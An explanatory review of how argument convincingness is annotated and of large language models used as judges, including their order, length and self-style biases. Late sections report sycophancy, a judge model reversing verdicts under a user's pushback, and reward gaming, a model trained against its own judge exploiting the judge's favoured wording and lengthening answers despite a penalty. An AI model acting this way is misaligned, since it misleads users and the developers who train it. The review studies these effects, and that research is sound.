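Predicting an average is even less useful if the average comes from the wrong group. Romberg and colleagues compared how experts, students and crowd workers rated the 304 debate comments in Dagstuhl-15512. Agreement on overall quality (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.44 among experts, 0.23 among students and 0.14 among crowd workers. They then calculated how far off a model would be, on the scale from 1 to 3, if it perfectly predicted one group's average rating of every comment but was tested against another group's averages.

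| Groups | Agreement when combined | Average error of the perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and students | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Students and crowd workers | 0.08 | 0.48 |

An error of 0.69 is very large on this scale. Wachsmuth and Werner had an error of only 0.45 when they gave every comment the same score, the experts' overall average. A model that predicted the students' ratings perfectly would therefore probably predict the experts' ratings less accurately than that single score did. Some of the error must be noise, since an average of three experts is not very stable. The students could also have scored more generously while ranking the comments the same way, but that alone would not explain why Romberg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the students' ratings and the experts'.

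Political groups are harder to compare than they look. In *The Moral Debater* (2022), six people ranked arguments by effectiveness. Their agreement was 0.29 overall, but 0.35 among the liberals and 0.51 among the conservatives, which the study takes as a sign that people with similar politics agree more. The measure, Kendall's W, depends on the size of the group, however. With random rankings it averages 1/m for m people, so 0.17 for six and 0.33 for three. It can be converted to the average rank correlation between two members of a group:

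(m × W − 1) / (m − 1).

If there were three people on each side, agreement would be 0.15 among all six, 0.03 among the liberals and 0.27 among the conservatives. The average of the two political groups is also 0.15, so these figures are no evidence that sharing someone's politics made agreement more likely.

A researcher can train a model to predict each person's answers instead of choosing groups in advance. Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to do this in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*. At one extreme, a single model learns the majority label. At the other, each annotator has a separate model trained only on that person's answers. The models between these extremes are similar to those that recommend films. They learn one list of numbers for the text and another for the annotator, and combine the two to predict that person's label.

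A simplified example shows how such a model can make different predictions for two readers. Suppose Argument 1 scores 3 for evidence and 1 for warmth, while Argument 2 scores 1 and 2. For a reader who weights evidence at 1 and warmth at 0.5, the totals are 3.5 and 2, so the model predicts that this reader will find Argument 1 more convincing. For a reader with weights of 0.2 and 1, the totals are 1.6 and 2.2, so it predicts Argument 2. In practice, the model learns the scores and weights itself, without labels such as "evidence" and "warmth", and readers who give similar answers get similar weights.

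The recommender models worked best, raising the average F1 score for individual annotators over the majority model's by up to 4 points when predicting how concrete a text was, 18 for whether a conclusion followed from its premise, and 19 for whether the conclusion added anything new. None of these tasks is about convincingness, and each dataset had only five annotators. Some of the gain may come from habits, such as one annotator answering "yes" more often than the others.

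The method needs enough answers from each person, and UKPConvArg1 has only about 22 per worker on average. That may be one reason why modelling individual tastes raised accuracy by only two points in Simpson and Gurevych's follow-up study. Another may be that the test used cleaned labels, which give no credit for predicting a minority view. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) instead uses a person's earlier writing to predict whether they will change their mind on ChangeMyView, so it does not depend on declared traits such as age or party.

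### The case for neutral readers

Habernal and Gurevych could reply that their collection avoids most of these problems, because both arguments in a pair defend the same side and two thirds of the workers reported no view on the topic. Comparing arguments for the same side does remove one large source of disagreement. Suppose a reader adds two points to any argument for their own side. If that side's argument is worth 3 points and the opposing one 4, the reader prefers the weaker argument, by 5 to 4. If both arguments are on the reader's side, they get 5 and 6, and the reader prefers the stronger one. The loyalty that probably affected the votes on debate.org would therefore mostly cancel out.

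Research on tailored messages gives the reply some indirect support. If people differed greatly in what convinces them, messages written for a particular kind of reader should work much better than general ones. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), some studies found that tailoring to personality or values helps, while other large studies found that it adds little to a good general message. But tailoring would also add little if readers differed in ways that their age, politics or personality test results don't reveal.

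The design can't remove differences in taste between arguments on the same side. One argument against assisted dying might appeal to scripture, and another to the risk that patients will be pressured. If religious readers add two points only to the first, the bonus does not cancel out. This can happen even with readers who have no view on assisted dying, since they may still be religious. Workers on UKPConvArg1 still disagreed a good deal. Even after the cleaning, the average worker matched the gold label on only about 76% of pairs, although carelessness and "equal" votes explain some of the mismatches.

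Using mostly neutral readers also limits what the labels can show. Campaigners, teachers and lawyers often have to convince people who already have an opinion, and those people may respond differently. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared a debate between AI systems with advice from a single system as ways to help people judge claims about COVID-19. People with mainstream beliefs did 15% better with the debate, while sceptics did only 5% better. Averaging can also hide some effects. If an editorial moved liberals one point to the left and equally many conservatives one point to the right, the average change would be zero. Ivanova and colleagues describe a collection of newspaper editorials built to show whether an editorial brings readers with opposing beliefs closer together or pushes them further apart.

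Researchers often can't check whose judgments a label represents. Romberg and colleagues found no information about the annotators for 45 of the 103 collections they examined, and only five collections whose creators had balanced the annotators' backgrounds. UKPConvArg1 is better documented, because its creators released each worker's votes and view of the topic. Researchers could use these to compare how often workers who agreed with a side, opposed it or had no view chose the same argument.

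## Large language models as judges of arguments

A large language model can judge arguments without training on convincingness labels. A researcher gives it the arguments with an instruction, such as "decide which of these two arguments is more convincing", and records the answer. The model's ability to judge arguments comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and from later training that rewarded the kinds of answer people or other models rated higher.

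Nobody fits the language model to a particular collection, so it is not specifically trained to favor the longer comment, which usually wins in UKPConvArg1. It may still favor long texts because of its original training, which outside researchers mostly can't inspect. Cross-topic evaluation is also much less informative, because researchers can hold a topic back only if they control the training data, and a language model may already have been trained on a public collection, including its labels.

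A language model may also pick a different argument when the order of the two is reversed, because it reads one after the other. Simpson and Gurevych's model doesn't have this problem because it scores each argument separately.

Early results were mixed. As Ocampo and colleagues recount, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 could assess some aspects of argument quality, while Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 ranked arguments less well than trained models. More recent tests have included newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4, though these are no longer the strongest available.

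### Agreement with the crowd

Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Olmo2 and Command-R families. The models judged 13,952 pairs of arguments, drawn from the 1,271 that Gienapp and colleagues had collected on 20 topics. One crowd worker had judged each pair, saying which argument was better or calling a tie, with separate answers for logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how far an argument helps to resolve the disagreement). The models answered the same questions three times, and the majority answer counted. In some runs, the instruction included three labelled examples from the same topic.

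The table gives averages over the three aspects.

| Judge | Same answer as the crowd | Published kappa | Spearman correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35.8% | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Always "A" | 46.9% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Olmo2-7B, with examples | 44.5% | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no examples | 50.8% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama-70B, with examples | 52.9% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The published kappas can't be ordinary Cohen's kappas, because random answers would then score about 0 and a judge that always says "A" exactly 0. The crowd chose "A" in about 47% of comparisons, "B" in about 40% and a tie in the remaining 13%. If Llama-70B used the three answers in the same proportions, it would agree with the crowd by chance on 0.47² + 0.40² + 0.13² = 40% of pairs, and its kappa would be

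(0.529 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.22.

That is slight to fair agreement, not the moderate agreement that 0.493 suggests.

The rankings measure the judges' ability better than the share of answers matched. Llama-70B matches only six percentage points more of the crowd's answers than a judge that always answers "A", but it ranks the arguments much better. Olmo2-7B matches 44.5% of the answers, mostly because it answers "B" very often and "B" is often the crowd's answer, but its ranking is unrelated to the crowd's.

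Each pair received only one vote, so the highest agreement a model could reach is unknown. Agreement of 52.9% would be close to human performance if a second worker matched the first on 55% of pairs, but poor if the two matched on 80%. The ranking is less affected because each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so unusual votes partly average out. The rank correlation of 0.48 is therefore probably a fairer summary, though noise must lower it too.

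The models also agreed with each other far more than with people. The rankings by Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlated at 0.82. The two models probably share some preferences that the crowd lacks, in which case a panel of several models would repeat their common mistakes instead of correcting them. Noise in the crowd's votes would produce some gap even without shared preferences, because it lowers a model's correlation with the crowd but not with another model. For noise to explain the whole gap, a second crowd's ranking would have to correlate with the first's at only about 0.34, which is possible but seems low for 22 votes per argument.

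Repeating the question is an even weaker check, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Llama-70B with examples gave the same answer in all three runs on every pair, but so did Mistral-7B, which matched the crowd on fewer than 40% of pairs.

### The same order, lower scores

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested 23 models as judges of longer texts, using 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each. The speeches came from IBM's work on Project Debater, a system built to debate people. Human experts gave 152 of them, and Project Debater and five simpler programs produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

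To compare the models with people, the researchers took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one member of each pair with a model, and checked whether agreement rose or fell. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a three-point difference as more serious than a one-point difference. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B did slightly better.

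A judge can score higher on this measure by using the scale as people do, without being better at telling good speeches from bad ones. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but its scores followed the average human ratings less closely. Many of the stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores. Qwen-72B, like the human raters, gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, but it gave speeches written by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the average human rating.

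Suppose people give three speeches scores of 4, 3.5 and 3, and a model gives them 4, 2.5 and 1.5. The model is a good replacement for people if the aim is to choose the best speech. It works less well if the aim is to accept every speech that scores at least 3, because people would accept all three and the model would accept only the first.

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the stronger models are more decisive, and that averaging 15 raters smooths out extreme human scores. Averaging can explain why people's mean ratings are less spread out than one model's ratings, but not why the model's mean for a whole group of speeches is two points lower than people's. The models may score incoherent text lower than people do, or they may detect old machine-written text and lower its score for that reason.

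The second possibility also affects the agreement figures. A judge that gave every expert speech a 4 and every GPT-2 speech a 1.5 would agree well with people across the whole collection, even though it could not tell a better expert speech from a worse one. Measuring the judge's agreement with people only on speeches from the same source would be a stricter test.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and five of the best judges, from different model families, rated these above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches. The judges had agreed well with people about speeches by humans and by much weaker programs, but it is uncertain whether they would also agree about fluent modern ones. Claude and Llama models also preferred the new speeches, so it is unlikely that GPT-4.1 was just favouring its own work. However, judges from different companies can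 all favour the polished style of current models.

### A majority is easier to match than a person

GPT-5-mini's apparent lead over people in *STATe-of-Thoughts* shrinks when both are measured the same way. The model agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

If 65% of readers prefer Argument 1 to Argument 2, the probability that two random readers choose the same argument is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. The probability that one random reader agrees with the majority is 0.65. A reader's expected agreement is therefore about ten points higher with the majority than with another random reader.

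The majority in the study also averaged 65% of readers. If GPT-5-mini sides with the majority on 72% of pairs and with the minority on 28%, it should agree with a randomly chosen reader about 0.72 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.35 = 57% of the time. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the model sided with the majority more often on pairs where people agreed more.

| Judge | Matches the majority | Matches one random reader |
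|---|---|---|
| A typical reader | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | about 57% |
| A program that always picks the majority's choice | 100% | 65% |

When compared on the same basis, GPT-5-mini did about as well as an additional human reader, or slightly better. It got 36 of 50 pairs right (72%), seven points above a typical reader, but with so few pairs, that lead could easily be due to chance. All the pairs were machine-written arguments for banning single-use plastics, so the result may not hold for other topics or for arguments written by people.

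The study's main statistic needs similar care. The researchers removed one reader at a time and found that, in 84% of comparisons, GPT-5-mini agreed with the remaining readers at least as well as that person had. But the model gets credit whenever it gives the same answer as the removed reader or is in the majority. A coin flip would match the majority half the time, and in the other half it would tie with the 35% of readers who were also in the minority. It would therefore score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 67%. A typical reader in the model's place would score about 78%. The model's 84% is the highest of the three, but it should be judged against a baseline of 67%.

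### Close pairs and reversed order

A presentation flip occurs when a judge changes its verdict because two arguments are shown in reverse order. For example, it chooses an argument about obesity over one about teamwork when the obesity argument comes first, but reverses its choice when the order is swapped. Here the judge is choosing by position rather than text, so we can't tell from either answer which argument it rates as more convincing.

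In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured these flips in two versions of Google's Gemma 4, one small (4B) and one large (31B). They showed the models 15,000 pairs of arguments from the recommendation data of Gretz and colleagues, each in both orders. A pair counted as resolved if the model preferred the same argument both times, and as unresolved if it flipped or called a tie.

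On resolved pairs, the small judge chose the argument with the higher human score 78.5% of the time and the large judge 80.4%. But the small judge left 33.5% of all pairs unresolved, nearly all because of presentation flips, while the large judge left 10.7% unresolved. The first three rows of this table are derived from these figures and cover all 15,000 pairs.

| Result | Small judge | Large judge |
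|---|---|---|
| Picks people's favourite in both orders | 52% | 72% |
| Picks the other argument in both orders | 14% | 18% |
| Unresolved | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Accuracy on resolved pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy if unresolved pairs count as half right | 69% | 77% |

The last row is close to what a user would get by asking once, with the two arguments in random order. When a judge's answer changes with the order, one order gives the right answer and the other the wrong one, so the user has an even chance of getting the right one. On this measure the large judge is ahead by eight points instead of two.

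Accuracy on resolved pairs overstates a judge's ability because the pairs it leaves unresolved tend to be the hard ones. In the study's separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic, the small judge left the most pairs unresolved on logic and the large one on rhetoric. Each judge was also most accurate on that same aspect, counting only the pairs it resolved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges were skipping hard pairs, not that they were better at judging those aspects.

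The gap between the two human scores made a large difference:

| | Near-ties (gap up to 0.25) | Clear cases (gap over 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, accuracy on resolved pairs | 55.0% | 93.3% |
| Large judge, accuracy on resolved pairs | 57.1% | 95.0% |
| Small judge, presentation flips | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Large judge, presentation flips | 16.6% | 2.6% |

The judges' accuracy of 55 to 57% on near-ties is hardly better than guessing, but this may be partly because the human scores are unreliable when they are so close. Each score comes from about ten yes/no votes. If seven of the ten people would recommend one argument and six the other, one changed vote removes the difference, and a new group of ten could easily reverse it. When people compared the two arguments directly, their choices matched the scores in only 66% of near-ties.

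The clear cases are more informative. The large judge almost never flips on them, so it flips mostly on pairs where people's preference is weak. Habernal and Gurevych saw no sign of this kind of similarity to human judgment in their 2016 models. The small judge still flips on more than a fifth of the clear cases, which people would presumably find easy, so its flips reflect its own limits as well as the closeness of the arguments.

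Clear cases are rare in the Gretz data, so high accuracy on them is not a reason to expect high accuracy in everyday use. A judge's overall accuracy depends heavily on how many of these easy pairs the researcher includes.

The large judge's scores also correlated with experts' scores about as strongly as the experts' scores correlated with each other. On the debate comments in Dagstuhl-15512, the correlations were 0.45 to 0.47 between the judge and each of the three experts, and 0.43 to 0.55 between the experts.

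Presentation order also affects the judgments of newer commercial models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* gave 20 model set-ups the facts of 15 real appeals on which the human judges had split, along with an argument for each side. The models had to decide each case, which is a different task from choosing the better argument. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 to 17% for GPT-5.1, 16 to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

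GPT-5-nano chose the first party 51% of the time overall, but an average close to 50% can hide verdicts that flip when the order of the parties is reversed. A judge may favor whoever comes first in some cases and whoever comes second in others, and these biases cancel out in the average. Detecting flips requires showing the judge each pair in both orders.

A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same. To allow for this, the researchers checked how often each model gave its usual answer to a case when it saw no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a larger reasoning budget did so 92% of the time. The researchers conclude that order has a substantial effect on almost every model, because Gemini's flip rate of 11% is higher than the remaining 8%. But a flip compares two answers, and two answers from a model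 that gives its usual one 92% of the time could differ in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of trials. Gemini's flips may therefore be ordinary variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 95 to 97% of the time, for which the same calculation gives at most 6 to 10%, so order does seem to have affected its verdicts.

Showing a model each pair of arguments in both orders, and discarding the pairs where its choice changes, makes its remaining verdicts more trustworthy. But this can't show that the verdicts rest on the right features, because a model that always picked the longer argument would make the same choice in either order.

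### What moves a judge

An argument's length may partly explain how language models score it. *STATe-of-Thoughts* had a model write 5,000 arguments on each of five proposals, and had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5 compare them. The number of characters alone accounted for 48 to 63% of the variation in scores when the final arguments copied the model's notes almost word for word, and for 20 to 42% when the model had more freedom to rewrite them. Adding the content and structure of each step as predictors raised the first range to 73–80%, so the judges were responding to more than length.

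These figures do not prove that judges chose arguments for their length, because the longer arguments sometimes had extra concluding sentences, and a judge might prefer an argument that has a conclusion. A preference for length would not necessarily differ from human judgement either, since people also usually chose the longer argument in UKPConvArg1. An agreement figure of 72% does not show whether a judge gives length the same weight as people do on the same texts.

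De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a similar preference for longer answers when the small Gemma model compared eight of its own answers to the same prompt. An answer that was one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Differences in topic can't explain this, because all eight answers dealt with the same problem from the same ethical viewpoint, but the longer answers may have contained more reasons.

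In the legal study, not all the models favoured the side that made more separate arguments. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, decided for that side 59% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43 to 45% of the time. Gemini may have favoured its own style, because it also wrote some of the arguments and tended to make the fewest points. The argument counts are also rough. Two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 submissions and reached the same number only once, so the researchers used a language model to count the rest.

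Substance had some influence too. The researchers gave one copy of a model a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in a case, and had it argue against a copy without the summary. The informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. It won 56 to 68% of the time with GPT-4o as the advocate, and 51 to 59% with the stronger GPT-5.1. This fits the idea that the judges reward good legal points, since a weaker advocate has more to gain from being told what they are.

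The model judges rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest and the two human experts did not, but this is only weak evidence that they judge differently. Each expert, a law graduate, saw each advocate in only 90 comparisons. GPT-4o won 44% with one expert and 49% with the other, and chance can move such a figure by about five points in either direction. The experts could well share the models' low rating of GPT-4o without it showing in so small a sample.

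The model judges preferred Gemini's arguments to GPT-4o's, but the first expert chose Gemini's only 33% of the time, clearly less than chance. This is a stronger sign that the models and experts judge differently. However, the second expert chose Gemini's arguments 48% of the time, and the experts barely agreed with each other, so the first expert's choices may reflect personal taste rather than what lawyers in general value. The experts also compared arguments for the same side, while the models decided between opposite sides. The comparison would be much cleaner if the models judged the experts' 180 pairs.

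In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models web pages that disagreed about controversial questions and altered the pages to see what changed the answers. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question, and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Altering the pages gives better evidence about causes than a correlation would. Newer models may respond differently.

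The setting in which a model sees an argument can matter as much as the argument itself. In another part of the legal study, each model first decided a case without arguments and then received GPT-5.1's argument for the losing side. With a larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it saw the argument in a fresh conversation, and in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its verdict. The researchers attributed this to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its verdict less often when it had already stated one, in 6 to 11% of trials instead of 17 to 19%. People also respond to social pressure, but a judge of arguments should ideally give the same argument the same weight in both settings.

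### Training a model to please a judge

A judge model's biases matter much more when researchers use its verdicts to train another model. A slight bias toward some kind of phrasing hardly matters if the judge only compares finished texts. But a model rewarded for every win will use that phrasing more and more, whether or not it improves the argument. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it.

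De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the small Gemma model to argue well about moral problems, hoping that it would also learn to judge them well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both of the competing duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted the results into scores using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties, then trained the model to be more likely to write in the style of the higher-scoring answers.

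The trained model's answers became more categorical. Words such as "must" and "should" increased by about one standard deviation, more than any other feature, and the judge also rewarded them most. Words that give reasons or admit objections, such as "because" and "though", became rarer. Of the language features that the judge clearly rewarded or penalised, 82% changed in the direction that raised its score. However, "may" and "might" also became more common, so the model did not become more dogmatic in every way.

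The researchers had tried to keep the answers from simply getting longer by deducting points for length. The penalty worked within each group of eight, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words because the penalty depended on how an answer's length compared with the others in its group. If three answers have 700, 800 and 900 words, the longest loses points. If all three grow by 300 words, the differences between them stay the same and so do the penalties, so the rule did not discourage the whole group from growing. Answers that contained more of the rewarded phrasing also tended to be longer.

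On tests outside the training, the model became more decisive without judging better:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its choice when the options of an ambiguous moral problem swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from either side of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way a user frames a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

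If consistency is a sign of good judgement, the first row shows progress. But the fables, which have an accepted answer, show a small but statistically clear loss. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the most readily available premise, usually the one the user supplied. That would explain the third row, though they did not test it directly.

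Including four well-chosen examples in the instruction, without any training, produced the same pattern even more strongly. The model changed its choice with the order of the options in only 2.1% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. However, it sided with the storyteller much less often, in 26.8% of cases, so greater consistency does not always come with more sycophancy.

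The researchers trained only one small model, which judged its own output, so a stronger, independent judge might have rewarded better qualities. Two variants of the training gave similar results, but each ran only once. Moral judgement also differs from convincingness. No people rated the trained model's arguments, and readers may find the categorical style more convincing.

The same gap affects the final step of *STATe-of-Thoughts*, which used GPT-5-mini's past verdicts to find promising combinations of content and structure. Arguments built on these combinations beat randomly planned arguments of the same length in 79% of comparisons. A language model again judged the comparisons, so they show that the search found arguments the model tends to choose. The evidence that people agree with the model comes from only 50 pairs in the original pool, whose arguments had not been selected to suit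 it.

Testing a judge on ordinary arguments may not show how it will behave on arguments written to get a favorable verdict from it. The small Gemma judge's overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric most often for the human-written arguments in the Gretz data, but for the trained model's answers, the overall verdict followed the verdict on dialectic most closely and the verdict on rhetoric least.

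The judge and the writer were the same model, so training also changed the judge. On the 6,433 pairs from the Gretz data that it resolved both before and after training, its accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of all 15,000 pairs that it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. The model had become steadier when choosing between moral options but less steady when choosing between arguments.
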